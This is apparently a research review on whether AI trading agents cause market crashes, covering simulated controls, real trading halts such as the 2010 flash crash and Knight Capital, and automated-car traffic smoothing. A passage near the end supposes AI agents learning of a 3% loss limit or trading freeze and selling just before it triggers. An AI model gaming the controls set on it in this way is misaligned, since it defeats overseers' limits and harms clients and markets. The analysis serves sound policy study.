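| No agents in the market | 0.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
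| Agents, no rule | 9.6% | 6.7% | 17.3% |
| Exchange pause | 8.2% | 6.7% | 12.9% |
| Freeze on agents' orders | 1.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| Loss limit | 3.6% | 3.3% | 9.2% |
| Freeze and loss limit | 1.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |

The freeze works against all three shocks because the first few sales trigger it, and most of the other orders never reach the market. The loss limit works well in the 2010-sized crash because DeepSeek agents sell mainly when they are already losing money, and by then the limit has stopped many of them. The limit is weaker against the headline, where agents sell before they have lost anything, and 6% of those runs still ended in a crash.

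A third control lets agents act on a headline only if a second source confirms it. This eliminated the effect of the false headline but did not change the effects of the other two shocks, in which the agents react to prices.

The loss limit stops the agent without selling its shares, which matters a great deal. A stop-loss order, which many investors use, instead sells automatically once the price has fallen by a set amount. When Wang and Saxena gave the agents stop-loss orders at the same 3% threshold, 400 of 450 shocks ended with the price down by more than half. Each round of sales pushed more agents past their thresholds, which is the runaway case of the earlier cascade formula.

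The freeze also produces false alarms. In an hour with no shock, it halted trading an average of 0.6 times among 400 DeepSeek agents and 2.4 times among 400 Gemini agents. To test whether the freeze traps investors in a share whose true value has fallen, Wang and Saxena lowered that value by 8%. Without controls, 400 agents pushed the price about 10% below the new value, and their clients finished 4.2 to 5.9 percentage points behind investors who held on. With the freeze and loss limit, the price still adjusted, ending within 0.1% of the new value.

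Wang and Saxena conclude that an exchange pause cannot replace controls inside the trading system. But their comparison doesn't isolate the effect of where a rule is applied, because the two rules also differ in sensitivity. An exchange that halted all trading after a 0.2% fall would presumably catch these crashes too, but it would interrupt everyone's ordinary trading many times a week. A freeze inside the trading system can be that sensitive because it stops only the AI agents. There is a clearer reason to put the loss limit inside the trading system, since a broker knows what each agent paid for its shares and an exchange generally doesn't.

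None of this protects the market from other sellers. Under either control the 2010-sized crash is still a fall of 9.2%.

### Many clients and two opinions

The crashes in that simulation last for minutes. Kohli, an independent researcher, modelled slower losses in retail portfolios that AI agents manage from day to day. The 20 shares in the model follow real US returns from 1990 to 2022. Half of the agents use the volatility check described earlier, and three in ten use the 15% loss rule. Kohli mainly measures how far the agents' own trading pushes down the whole market over five days, at the threshold of the worst 1% of cases. When agents manage 5% of the market, this fall is between 1.4% and 2%, depending on the set of runs.

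Exchange halts do little about losses of this size. The model halts all trading when shares fall 7% in a day. Even when AI agents managed a fifth of the market, every agent ran automatic risk rules, and prices fell in proportion to sales, the halt took effect on only 0.32% of days.

The earlier finding that all these agents form views like about two independent investors comes from the average correlation between two agents' opinions. A share of each opinion, 0.4, is personal to the client, which leaves 0.6 that can overlap. Of this remainder, 0.48 is common to all AI providers. The other 0.52 is common only to agents with the same provider, and at today's concentration of 0.66, two random agents share a provider 66% of the time. The correlation is therefore

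0.6 × (0.48 + 0.52 × 0.66) = 0.49.

For a very large group, the effective number of independent members is 1 divided by the correlation, or 2.0. Perfect provider diversity removes only the 0.66, so the number rises only to 3.5. More personal advice would raise it further, to about 6 if the personal share were 0.8, even at today's concentration.

Kohli then tested possible remedies by changing one thing at a time while keeping the clients and the underlying returns the same. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals:

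| Change | Effect on the worst market-wide losses |
|---|---|
| Ten equal AI providers | +0.2% (±5) |
| Personal share of opinions raised to 0.8 | +6% (±3) |
| Sales spread over five days | −24% (±6) |
| Cap on agents' total trading on heavy days | −35% (±4) |
| Risk rules that differ between agents | −52% (±6) |
| The last three together | −63% (±4) |

Provider diversity had almost no effect because it does not change the risk rules that cause the market-wide selling. The successful measures all act on those rules or on the selling that follows. The cap limited trading on 14.6% of days when used alone, but on only 0.7% when combined with the other two measures. Clients' risk-adjusted returns did not measurably fall.

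More personal advice even made the worst losses slightly larger, because of how Kohli models prices. The effect of an imbalance between buying and selling grows with its square root, so an extra sale lowers the price less when a share already has a large imbalance. Suppose agents have bought four units of one share and sold four of another, and then sell one unit of each. The first imbalance goes from 4 to 3 and its effect from 2 to 1.73. The second goes from −4 to −5 and its effect from −2 to −2.24. Each price drops by about a quarter of a point, whereas with no initial imbalance each would have dropped by a whole point. Shared opinions create such imbalances and so reduce the effect of common selling on prices. When Kohli made price effects proportional to sales, this reduction was no longer detectable.

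The best remedy also depends on the rule that causes the selling. For agents that sell when volatility rises, varying the rules cut losses by 65%, while spreading out the sales cut them by 19%. For agents that sell after a large loss, spreading out the sales cut losses by 34%, and varying the rules had no clear effect. A regulator who required only one of these measures could easily pick the less effective one.

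### Where model monoculture does matter

Other studies attribute the danger to model monoculture. Much of their apparent disagreement with Kohli arises because the studies count different things as losses.

Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, gave seven language models the same 64 trading situations. They set aside the part of each model's order that responded to the gap between the price and the share's true value, and compared what was left. These leftovers were more alike in more capable models, and having the same provider made no significant difference. If the leftovers have variance σ² and average correlation ρ, the variance of their average across N models is

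ρσ² + (1 − ρ)σ²/N.

Adding models shrinks the second term but not the first. Kohli's 0.48 is the ratio of the first term, which was 0.010 here, to the variance for one model, which was 0.021.

Ross and colleagues then put one model at a time into a simulated market alongside traders who bought and sold at random. Their measure of loss is mispricing, the distance between the price and the true value. When the models had accurate information, more AI traders meant more accurate prices. When all of them read the same misleading commentary, mispricing reached five to seven times that of a market with only random traders. Nobody in this market has to sell to limit a loss, so the experiment doesn't test the mechanism behind Kohli's crashes. Each setting also had only three to five runs.

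*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* measures loss as the capital needed to cover failures by the agents themselves. A single agent needs $2,245. In a fleet of 256 independent agents, the figure falls to $153 per agent, because they seldom fail together. If all 256 share a base model, it is $782, about five times as much. This cost falls on whoever runs the agents and need not involve market prices.

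*Representation Homogeneity and Systemic Instability in AI-Dominated Financial Markets* (2026) comes closest to disagreeing with Kohli. In its model, agents that perceive the market in similar ways make the same forecasting errors at the same time, so their orders concentrate on one side. Fragility begins at a critical level of similarity, before the agents become identical. The paper therefore suggests that diversity may be indispensable. But this means diversity in how agents interpret the market, and the results of Ross and colleagues give little reason to think that changing providers would supply it.

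Kohli also found that provider diversity helps a lot when a false signal affects only one provider. The market fell by about 1.05% when the signal affected only the largest provider, which had 80% of agents, and by 0.19% when it affected one of ten equal providers. But when the same signal reached every provider, the market fell by about 1.2% whether there were a few providers or ten equal ones.

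| Study | Loss measured | Effect of using more models or providers |
|---|---|---|
| Ross and colleagues | Distance of the price from true value | Probably small, since capable models agree across providers |
| *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* | Capital to cover agents' own failures | Large, if the models fail independently |
| Kohli, ordinary conditions | Market-wide fall from agents' selling | None detectable |
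| Kohli, one faulty provider | Market-wide fall from the fault | Large |
| Wang and Saxena | Deepest fall within an hour | Depends on which models join |

In the last row, Wang and Saxena divided 400 agents among their three models, and the 2010-sized crash reached 12.8%, compared with 17.3% for DeepSeek alone. The improvement came from replacing DeepSeek agents with agents whose markets fell less, rather than from diversity. The three models on their own gave 9.2%, 17.3% and 10.8%, which average 12.4%, so the mixture did about as well as its average member. A market with only Luna agents would have done better than the mixture.

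How much AI traders herd in real markets remains unknown. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), a survey, cites Federal Reserve experiments in which language models herded less than people did, but it found no study that applies standard herding measures to live trading by AI agents.

### Changing the traders

Some simulations keep the trading rules fixed and vary the traders or how they trade. In *Dissecting AI Trading*, Ouyang and Sui (2026) had 20 copies of a language model trade a share whose dividends made it worth exactly 14 units. Of the 14 models they tested, some kept the price close to that value and others produced severe bubbles. The agents often identified the share as overpriced in their written reasoning but bought it anyway with the aim of reselling it.

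Ouyang and Sui then told every agent to pay less attention to recent price trends and more to the share's underlying value. This made bubbles smaller, and the opposite instruction made them bigger. Ouyang and Sui suggest that regulators could require such instructions in commercial trading agents. The requirement would cost little, but a regulator would have to check every agent's instructions, and in real markets nobody can tell the agents what a share is worth.

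Another option is to add participants whose job is to steady the market. *Agent Bazaar* (2026) tested this in a simulated market for goods, where usually only one seller survived and charged exploitative prices. With three stabilising firms, prices became less exploitative but bankruptcies continued. With five, prices were stable and fewer than 20% of firms went bankrupt. The value traders in Wang and Saxena's market do a similar job. Doubling their demand cut the 2010-sized crash with 400 agents from 17.3% to 8.6%. In a real crash, somebody would have to pay such traders to keep buying.

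### What drives the results

Market depth largely determines how many agents it takes to cause a crash. Wang and Saxena's market resembles that of a thinly traded stock, so 300 agents holding $9 million of shares between them were enough to crash it every time. In a market five times deeper, it took about 1,500 agents. That is roughly 1% of the AI trading accounts that the US broker Robinhood reported in September 2026, though the agents would all have to trade the same share in the same way.

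The timing of the agents' decisions also affected the crashes. When each agent had its own decision cycle of between one and ten minutes, 400 agents crashed the market after the false headline in only 13% of runs, but 600 still did so in 97%. Faster agents were more dangerous, and 400 DeepSeek agents deciding every minute deepened the 2010-sized crash to 35.9%. Across these variations, the freeze and loss limit kept every fall within 1.1 percentage points of the level without agents.

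The losses in Kohli's simulations depend heavily on how sales are assumed to affect prices. Under the square-root rule, losses roughly double when the agents' share of the market quadruples. In a version where price effects are proportional to sales and all agents use risk rules, losses more than triple, from 3.1% to 10.5%. The benefit of the three combined measures varies much less, staying between 59% and 70% under 14 alternative assumptions.

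In other models, the choice of price-impact rule determines whether a problem exists. *Square-Root Price Impact Is Necessary for Endogenous Manipulation Cycles in Learning-Agent Markets* (2026) places one learning agent among retail traders who follow each other. As the title indicates, the agent's manipulation cycles depend on the square-root rule.

Simulated traders may also be a poor substitute for real ones. In *LLM Trading*, Henning, Ojha and colleagues (2025) found that language models varied less in their strategies than people and did not reliably produce the large bubbles seen in experiments with people. *Agentic Trading* (2026), another survey, recommends treating such simulations as a way to generate hypotheses. That seems right for the size of the losses, but the ranking of the rules is more credible, at least for agents that behave like the simulated ones.

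The most serious gap is that no agent in either main simulation adapts to the rules. Wang and Saxena didn't tell the models about any freeze or loss limit when measuring their decisions, and Kohli's agents follow fixed formulas. Real agents would have reasons to adapt. When bad news is true, agents that sell before a freeze get a better price than those that have to wait until it ends. If platforms had to use different risk rules, the clients whose agents sold last would do worst in a crash, so competing platforms might all move towards selling early until their rules were alike again.

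Agents could anticipate even the loss limit, which stops an agent once it has lost 3%. An agent that learned about the limit could sell everything at a 2.9% loss. If many agents did this, the limit would start to act like the stop-loss orders that made the simulated crashes much worse.

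## What trading halts have done in real markets

Stock traders have long sold just ahead of known limits. US markets first adopted trading halts after the crash of October 1987, according to Vereckey in *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers*, so traders have had decades to learn where the triggers are. Most of those traders were people or fairly simple programs, but the record still shows how a pause affects participants who, unlike the simulated AI traders, know it's coming.

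### Halts for the whole market, bands for single shares

A market-wide halt stops trading in every US share. It starts when the S&P 500, an index of 500 large companies, falls 7% below the previous day's close, and it lasts 15 minutes. A fall of 13% triggers another 15-minute halt, and a fall of 20% closes the markets for the day. The first two thresholds stop applying at 3:25 p.m., 35 minutes before the close.

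Limit Up-Limit Down, the moving price band in Wang and Saxena's simulation, applies to individual shares. According to the LULD Plan Operating Committee's *Annual Report for 2025* (2026), the simulation's 5% band is the one for large companies' shares priced above $3, while most smaller companies' shares have a 10% band. The exchanges call the 15 seconds at the edge of the band a "limit state". If somebody fills or cancels the order at the edge in that time, trading does not pause.

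Most limit states end without a pause. In 2025 there were 97,195 limit states and only 10,763 pauses, or about 43 pauses per trading day. Roughly 65% of the pauses were in smaller companies' stocks priced at $3 or more, about 1.6 a year per stock. The thousand or so large companies had about 0.4 pauses a day between them, or one per company per decade. The committee, which consists of the exchanges and the brokers' self-regulatory body, saw no need to adjust the bands. But the committee mainly counts events, which doesn't show whether the pauses improved prices.

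The case for halts is that traders in a falling market may need time more than anything else. Those who would buy at a lower price may not be watching, or may first want to check whether a rumour is true. Those who have borrowed to buy shares have to post more collateral as prices fall, and if the money doesn't arrive in time, their brokers sell the shares. A fifteen-minute halt can give them enough time to send it.

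*Circuit breakers and market runs* (Bongaerts, De Luca and Van Achter, 2024) compares a rush to sell shares to a bank run. An investor who is happy to hold a share at $100 may still sell if she expects others to push it to $90 before she can get out. If everyone reasons like this, the price falls without any bad news. A halt can stop the selling, provided investors use the time to find out that the share is still worth $100. Bongaerts and colleagues also warn that researchers understand halts poorly and often can't tell how best to design them.

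### Five seconds in May 2010

On 6 May 2010, US share prices collapsed and recovered in just over half an hour. The official account came from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US share trading, and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, quotes that account at length and adds an analysis of every trade in the E-mini, the main futures contract on the S&P 500.

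At 2:32 p.m., when traders were already nervous, a mutual fund group began selling 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to hedge shares it owned. Its program was set to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price. This created a feedback loop, because the program sold faster whenever other traders traded more, even if they were only passing contracts back and forth. According to the official report, high-frequency firms traded more than 27,000 contracts in 14 seconds shortly before the low, while adding only about 200 to their holdings.

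By 2:45 the program had sold about 35,000 contracts, and the remaining buy orders covered fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1% of the level at the start of the day. At 2:45:28 the exchange's software paused trading for five seconds. This software checks for stop-loss orders that would trigger one another and move the price more than six index points, or about half a percent. During the pause, traders could enter, change or cancel orders, but no trades could take place. An auction then set a new starting price, and the E-mini steadied and began to rise.

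The pause covered only the futures. Individual shares had no similar pause at the time, and automatic sell orders from small investors kept arriving after the futures had begun to recover. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 shares and funds took place at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 levels. By 3:08 most prices were back to normal.

CME Group (2010), which owns the futures exchange, credited the pause with "ultimately leading to the market rally". It has an interest in thinking so, but the timing is consistent with its claim. The pause came exactly at the contract's low of the day (Institute for Financial Markets, 2011).

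This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the software pauses trading only when the price is plunging through a nearly empty order book, and such plunges often reverse by themselves. Even a pause with no effect would tend to occur near a low. On the other hand, the selling program kept running until about 2:51, while prices were rising, so the recovery didn't depend on the seller stopping. The shares that kept falling without a pause offer a rough comparison, but they were already harder to trade. The events of one afternoon show only that a fast recovery can follow a very short pause. To separate the effect of the pause from its timing, researchers would need to compare many similar plunges with and without a pause.

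The crash of 6 May 2010 also shows that prices can collapse without anybody behaving abnormally. Kirilenko and colleagues compared the trading of the 16 most active high-frequency accounts that day with their trading over the previous three days. The relationship between prices and these accounts' holdings did not change when prices fell. The accounts had little room to absorb the selling. High-frequency traders and other short-term intermediaries together never held more than 6,000 contracts, against a sale of 75,000. Shortly before the pause, the high-frequency accounts also sold about 2,000 contracts that they had bought earlier, and prices dropped further as they sold.

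Kirilenko and colleagues make no causal claim from these patterns, because prices and holdings influence each other. Their paper is also not an independent check on the official report, which drew partly on an early draft of it. Later researchers have stressed other factors, such as a breakdown in the usual link between the futures and the largest S&P 500 fund. One study of the seller's own trades, quoted by the broker Themis Trading, leaves open the possibility that the crash "really is the product of agent interaction".

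The SEC approved trial pauses for single shares in June 2010. A Joint CFTC-SEC Advisory Committee (2011) made recommendations in February of the next year. FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash* reports that members thought the five-second pause had worked well but could be too short after major news. The SEC approved Limit Up-Limit Down and revised market-wide halts in 2012, according to its *New Measures to Address Market Volatility*.

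### The morning of 24 August 2015

The new bands had their first severe test on 24 August 2015, when fears about China's economy sent US shares sharply lower at the opening. The TRADE's *Market opening failures increased summer volatility* reports that the SEC counted 1,278 trading halts that day, about 30 times the daily average for 2025. Most were in exchange-traded funds, which hold a basket of shares and trade like a single share. Markets Media's *August Volatility Draws SEC Scrutiny on ETFs* reports that an SEC commissioner cited an estimate of about 85%. Some funds traded far below the value of the shares they held.

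Dealers normally keep a fund's price close to the value of the shares it holds. Suppose a fund holds ten shares worth $10 each and its own price slips to $95. A dealer can buy the fund, sell the ten shares for $100 and keep the $5. But if three of the shares are paused, the dealer can't sell them, and they may reopen 20% lower. The ten shares would then be worth $94, and the dealer would lose $1. A cautious dealer therefore doesn't buy, and the fund keeps falling until it soon hits its own price band and is paused too. Each pause was meant to help buyers value one security, but together the pauses removed the prices buyers needed to value the funds.

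Many of the pauses also resulted from the way the rule set the first price band. If a share didn't trade in the opening auction, the rule centred the band on the midpoint between the best bid and the best offer. In a panic, that midpoint can be far from what the share is worth. With a bid of $60 and an offer of $96, the midpoint is $78, and even a 10% band ends at $85.80. If buyers and sellers agree that the share is worth $94, they can't trade at that price, and bids collect at the band's upper limit until trading pauses. According to the exchanges' analysis, in a paper on the SEC's website, most halts occurred in securities with no trade in the opening auction.

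Since July 2016, the rule has used the previous day's closing price instead of the midpoint in such cases. A regulator could fix this because the fault was in one line of the rule. The problem of linked prices is harder to fix because any pause in trading a share also removes information about everything that contains it.

### China's four days of market-wide halts

China introduced market-wide halts at the start of 2016. A move of 5% in the CSI 300, an index of large Chinese companies, stopped trading for 15 minutes, and a move of 7% closed the market for the day. On 4 January, the first trading day of the year, the index fell 5%, trading stopped, and within about seven minutes of the restart the index was down 7%. On 7 January the index fell 5% soon after the opening and reached 7% about two minutes after trading resumed. The market was open for roughly a quarter of an hour that day, and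 the authorities suspended the rule that evening.

Wang, Kim and colleagues examined both days in *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China* and judged the halts a failure. They also looked at spillovers between China's A shares, which trade in yuan, and its B shares, which trade in foreign currency.

Even without panic, China's thresholds were too close together. Suppose the index is down 5% and its movements over the rest of the day are random, with a standard deviation of 2%. The chance that it reaches a 7% loss before the close is about one in three. In the US, where the next threshold after 7% is 13%, the chance of falling from one to the other under the same assumptions is about one in 370. So a Chinese investor who wanted to sell during the first halt had good reason to do so as soon as it ended, because the next halt would last until the next morning.

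### The magnet effect

Traders call this rush towards a threshold the magnet effect. *Circuit Breakers and Market Volatility* (Subrahmanyam, 1994) showed in theory how it can arise. Investors who fear that a halt will stop them from trading bring their trades forward, which can make prices more variable and the fall steeper.

*The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) develops a fuller model in which nobody has to panic. Investors disagree about a share's prospects, and the optimists borrow to buy more of it. They can tolerate the debt as long as they can sell at any moment. They can't sell once the market closes, so they have to reduce their debts before then, and the pessimists end up holding more of the shares. The price at closure therefore reflects the pessimists' valuation. Investors anticipate this, so the price starts to drop while closure is still only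 a possibility.

As a simplified example of how this feeds on itself, suppose closure would take 5% off the price, and every 1% fall raises the chance of closure by 10 percentage points. Each 1% fall then takes a further 0.5% off today's price, which makes closure even more likely. In the earlier cascade formula, g is 0.5, so an initial 1% fall grows to 2%.

Chen and colleagues find that volatility rises drastically as the price nears the trigger and that trading surges. A 2017 version of the paper, by Chen, Petukhov and Wang, says that having a halt rule makes the price more likely to reach the trigger. The published version finds that halts can lower or raise investors' overall welfare, because they block useful trades that spread risk but also block trades based on mistaken beliefs.

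Their empirical analysis supports the model's predictions. But the magnet effect is hard to test, because any market that has just fallen 6% is likely to be volatile, whether or not a 7% fall would trigger a halt. A convincing test would compare similar falls with and without a halt threshold. The US rules allow a limited version of this comparison, since a 7% fall stops trading at 3:20 p.m. but not at 3:30.

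The main US evidence comes from March 2020, when the pandemic set off the 7% halt four times:

| Date | Time of halt | S&P 500 at the close |
|---|---|---|
| 9 March | 9:34 a.m. | −7.6% |
| 12 March | 9:35 a.m. | −9.5% |
| 16 March | 9:30 a.m. | −12.0% |
| 18 March | 12:56 p.m. | −5.2% |

The index did not fall by as much as 13% on any of the four days, so there was no second halt like China's. A working group of exchanges and trading firms concluded in 2021 that the halts had calmed the market without doing harm. Its members help to run the system and were in effect judging their own work, but the absence of a second halt is at least consistent with their conclusion.

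These days provide much less evidence about the magnet effect. On three of them, the index had fallen 7% within five minutes of the opening, because bad news overnight had already pushed prices most of the way there. Traders had almost no time to sell in anticipation of a halt. The index approached the threshold slowly only on 18 March, and one case isn't enough to show whether the effect occurs. On three of the four days, the index closed below the level that had triggered the halt, as one would expect if the bad news was real.

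The evidence for a magnet effect is strongest in China, as the theory predicts, because the threshold for a long closure was only two percentage points beyond the threshold for a short one. The effect may be small in the US, where the thresholds are further apart. Learning agents could make it larger, because an agent that has estimated the chance of a closure can act within milliseconds, and many agents could do so at the same time.

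### Controls inside the trading firm

A halt applies to every trader, after prices have moved. Regulators also require trading firms to check their own orders before sending them to the market. The main US rule, adopted by the SEC in November 2010, applies to brokers with direct access to an exchange. They must have controls reasonably designed to block erroneous orders and orders that would put a customer or the firm over a preset credit or capital limit. The chief executive must certify the controls every year.

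EU law is more specific about the software. Since 2018, firms that use trading algorithms have had to test them away from the live market and introduce them cautiously. They must cap the price, value and size of orders and the number of messages they send. Their monitoring systems must raise an alert within five seconds of a problem, and they need a "kill functionality" that can cancel all their unexecuted orders at once.

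The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes what can happen without such controls. Knight was a broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. In July 2012, as it prepared to join a new programme at the New York Stock Exchange, a technician copied the new code to seven of its eight order-routing servers but missed the eighth, which still held code that Knight had stopped using in 2003. This old code had originally counted the shares it bought or sold so that it would stop when a customer's order was complete. In 2005, Knight moved the counting function elsewhere without retesting the old code.

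The new code used the same signal that had once activated the old code. When trading opened on 1 August, seven servers worked, while the eighth sent orders without recording that they had been filled. From 212 small customer orders, it produced 4 million trades in 154 stocks within 45 minutes. Knight ended up owning about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and owing $3.15 billion of shares it had sold without owning. It lost more than $460 million. In 37 of the stocks, the price moved by more than 10% and Knight accounted for over half of all trading.

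Before the market opened, an internal system at Knight sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error, but the emails weren't designed as alerts and nobody acted on them. The unwanted shares piled up in an account with a $2 million limit, but that limit wasn't connected to the software that sent the orders. The positions grew by about $2.5 million a second on average, so an automatic limit would have stopped them almost at once. Instead, staff had to watch a screen that didn't display the limits and lagged when trading was heavy. While trying to fix the problem, they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, and those servers began sending unwanted orders too.

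This is a strong case for hard limits enforced by software, and for a switch that turns a system off before anyone has diagnosed the fault. WilmerHale's *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC* also concludes that firms need controls to halt a system when it behaves abnormally. But a kill switch would not have undone the trades already made, and Knight would still have had to get rid of the positions it had accumulated by then.

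The legal duty was already in force at the time. Knight paid $12 million to settle the case, far less than the $460 million it lost trading. A larger fine probably wouldn't have made much difference. The prospect of such a loss was already a powerful deterrent, but deterrents only influence choices, and nobody at Knight chose to leave the old code on the eighth server. To prevent such accidents, a regulator has to check that the limits are connected and working, which is more work than writing the rule.

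Controls at each firm also don't guarantee a stable market. In May 2010, many firms' systems paused automatically when prices moved too far, to protect the firms from bad data or unexpected losses. The official report lists these pauses among the reasons buyers disappeared for individual shares. Each pause was prudent, like the daily risk checks in Kohli's simulation, but it left fewer buyers and sellers in the market.

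### Triggers, venues and restarts

In a moving band, the reference price follows the market. This allows for genuine changes in value, but it also lets a steady fall continue without a pause, as happened in Wang and Saxena's simulation. A fixed reference, such as yesterday's close, sets a firm limit on how far prices can fall that day, but traders can tell when the market is nearing it. Regulators have to accept one of these weaknesses or combine the two types of trigger, as the US does during the day.

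ABC News' *US stock markets to launch overnight trading late Sunday* (2026) reports that several US exchanges were due to introduce trading from 9 p.m. to 4 a.m., starting on 6 December 2026, mainly for overseas investors. Brokers and private venues already offered overnight trading, but it made up only 0.8% of total volume in the second quarter of 2026, up from 0.1% in 2021. Analysts expect larger price swings than during the day. With so little trading, a fairly small group of similar AI agents could move prices a long way.

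The rules for the new session, set out in the SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Order Granting Approval of the Twenty-Seventh Amendment* (2026), use a fixed price band based on the official close and the last sale as of 7:45 p.m. The lower edge is 20% below the lower of the two prices, and the upper edge is 20% above the higher one. For a share that closed at $100 and then fell to $97, the band runs from $77.60 to $120 all night. Funds that multiply market movements get proportionally wider bands, so a fund with triple exposure can move 60%.

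Reaching the edge doesn't trigger a pause, but the exchange that lists the share may declare a halt if it thinks one is needed. The halt lasts for the rest of the overnight session. The exchanges describe this as a first phase and plan to revise it once they have data.

Discretion makes the halt harder to anticipate, which might weaken the magnet effect. But a person then has to decide, possibly in the middle of the night, and traders can't know in advance whether they will be locked in. Honest investors and opportunists can both plan around a published trigger more easily. In the model of Chen and colleagues, the magnet effect comes from the prospect of being unable to trade, so a long halt of uncertain timing could still make investors sell early.

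The overnight band applies to every open venue. This matters because, according to Subrahmanyam's paper, traders move to a smaller market when a halt seems likely on the main one, and prices on the smaller market then become more variable. In 2010, trading in the futures paused while trading in the shares continued. In 2015, according to Compliance Week's *Exchanges join forces to harmonize trading halts* (2016), differences in when and how exchanges responded made the disruption worse, and the exchanges then set out to align their procedures.

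Much of that work concerned the restart. A pause of fixed length can end before enough buyers have arrived, and the price then falls far enough to trigger another pause. US exchanges now reopen a share through an auction with a limited price range. If buyers and sellers don't match within the range, the exchange extends the pause by five minutes, widens the range and tries again. China's rule had no such extension, so trading resumed after 15 minutes even if there were too few buyers.

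The overnight rules may leave out auctions because auctions need participants. MEMX's *Evolving Investor Protections for 24-Hour Trading* (2025), the exchange's poll of its members, suggests that pauses could be useful at night for a handful of heavily traded shares, because an auction could set a new reference price for them. For other shares, the SEC prefers to wait for a session with more buyers. The owner of a share halted at 10 p.m. therefore can't sell it on any US exchange until at least 4 a.m.

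## What ramp meters, speed limits and automated cars have done to road traffic

Traffic is easier to experiment on than a stock market. Researchers have let a jam form on a test track and then switched one car's controller on and off. In 2000, Minnesota turned off the ramp meters, which are traffic lights on entrance ramps that limit how fast cars join a freeway, across a whole metropolitan area. Such tests show the effect of a rule more clearly than the record of trading halts can, although most of the drivers in them are people.

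### How a jam forms without an obstacle

Suppose a line of cars is moving at 10 metres per second and the first one slows to 8. If the next driver reacts a second late, her gap shrinks by 2 metres. To restore it, she has to drive more slowly than the car ahead, say at 7 metres per second for two seconds. The driver behind her then faces a drop of 3 metres per second instead of 2. Even a very small overreaction by each driver can grow large along the line. If every driver slows by 5% more than the one ahead, a drop of 1 km/h becomes a drop of 30 km/h after 70 cars.

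This doesn't happen on a fairly empty road, because a driver with a long gap can accept losing 2 metres of it, so the disturbance dies out. Traffic becomes unstable only above a critical density, which *Traffic jams without bottlenecks* (Sugiyama, Fukui and colleagues, 2008) puts at about 25 vehicles per kilometre in data from a Japanese freeway.

They also produced a jam on a test track. They spaced 22 cars evenly around a circle 230 metres long and asked the drivers to cruise at about 30 km/h and follow the car ahead safely. Traffic flowed smoothly at first, but small differences between the gaps grew, and within about three minutes five cars were jammed. Cars kept leaving the front of the jam while others joined the back, so it travelled backwards around the circle at about 20 km/h, the same speed as jams on real freeways. Cars outside the jam moved freely at about 40 km/h.

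The track had no junction, hill or accident that could have caused the jam. According to Sugiyama and colleagues, a bottleneck on a real road only triggers a jam, by pushing the density above a critical value. In their mathematical model, smooth flow is unstable above that density and the jam is stable. So the jam is another stable state that nobody wants, and it can form even when every driver is competent.

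### One controlled car on a ring

Stern, Cui and colleagues (2017) repeated the experiment in Arizona with 21 or 22 cars on a 260-metre ring (*Dissipation of stop-and-go waves via control of autonomous vehicles*). They told the drivers to drive as if in rush hour and to catch up whenever a gap opened. In one car, software could take over the accelerator and brake. It kept the car close to the traffic's average speed, so a gap opened when the car ahead sped up and closed when that car braked. A car driven this way brakes less over the same distance and gives the cars behind it a steadier car to follow.

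In the first experiment, Stern and colleagues waited for a wave to appear, switched the software on and then changed its target speed in steps:

| Target speed of the controlled car | Standard deviation of speeds (m/s) | Hard braking per car per km | Fuel (litres per 100 km) | Cars per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, wave present | 3.31 | 8.58 | 24.6 | 1,827 |
| 6.5 m/s | 1.69 | 3.45 | 18.0 | 1,780 |
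| 7.0 m/s | 0.67 | 0.21 | 15.0 | 1,915 |
| 7.5 m/s | 0.64 | 0.12 | 14.1 | 2,085 |
| 8.0 m/s | 1.56 | 2.50 | 17.7 | 1,952 |
| 7.5 m/s again | 1.14 | 0.31 | 16.7 | 1,938 |
| None again | 1.44 | 2.95 | 17.4 | 2,133 |

At 7.5 metres per second, the controlled car matched the traffic almost exactly and hardly needed to slow down. At 8, only 7% higher, it was slightly faster than the traffic, so it kept catching up with the car ahead and started a new wave, which undid much of the benefit. The traffic was also stable only while the control was running. The wave came back after the human driver took over again, because the other drivers had not learned to drive more smoothly.

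In a second experiment, a trained driver controlled the car instead, trying to hold a speed that an observer outside the ring had worked out from the previous lap. The standard deviation of speeds fell by half. In a third, software estimated the right speed using only the car's own average speed over the past 38 seconds. The standard deviation fell by 55% and fuel use by 28%, but slightly fewer cars got round the ring per hour.

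These percentages probably overstate the method's benefit, because they compare the wave with the best period under control. Each experiment was run only once, so the differences between the three controllers could be chance. The sequence in the first experiment is harder to dismiss as chance, because the wave faded under control, returned when the target was too high, faded again and returned when control ended.

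### A hundred cars on Interstate 24

A ring is an easy place to test this because the number of cars never changes, nobody can change lanes, and the controlled car's steadying effect travels all the way round to the car in front of it. In November 2022, a group of universities called the CIRCLES consortium tested controlled cars on Interstate 24 near Nashville, which carries more than 150,000 vehicles a day and has stop-and-go traffic every rush hour.

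*Traffic Control via Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2024) describes a mixed fleet of 100 cars whose speed the researchers' software could control. A central planner calculated target speeds from data about the traffic ahead, and each car followed its target as far as conditions around it allowed. The researchers expected these cars to make up 1–3% of the traffic, so each would have 30 to 100 ordinary drivers around it. Cameras above the road tracked every vehicle.

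Hayat, Alanqary and colleagues (2023), in *Traffic smoothing using explicit local controllers*, measured the effect of one of the 100 cars on one morning. The variance of speeds over the 1.4 km behind it was half that of the cars in front. The effect was strongest within 200 to 400 metres, and oscillations reappeared about 600 metres back. Halving the variance lowers the standard deviation by 29%, compared with reductions of 50–81% on the ring. Because the study compared cars ahead with cars behind, some of the difference could come from a wave that was fading anyway.

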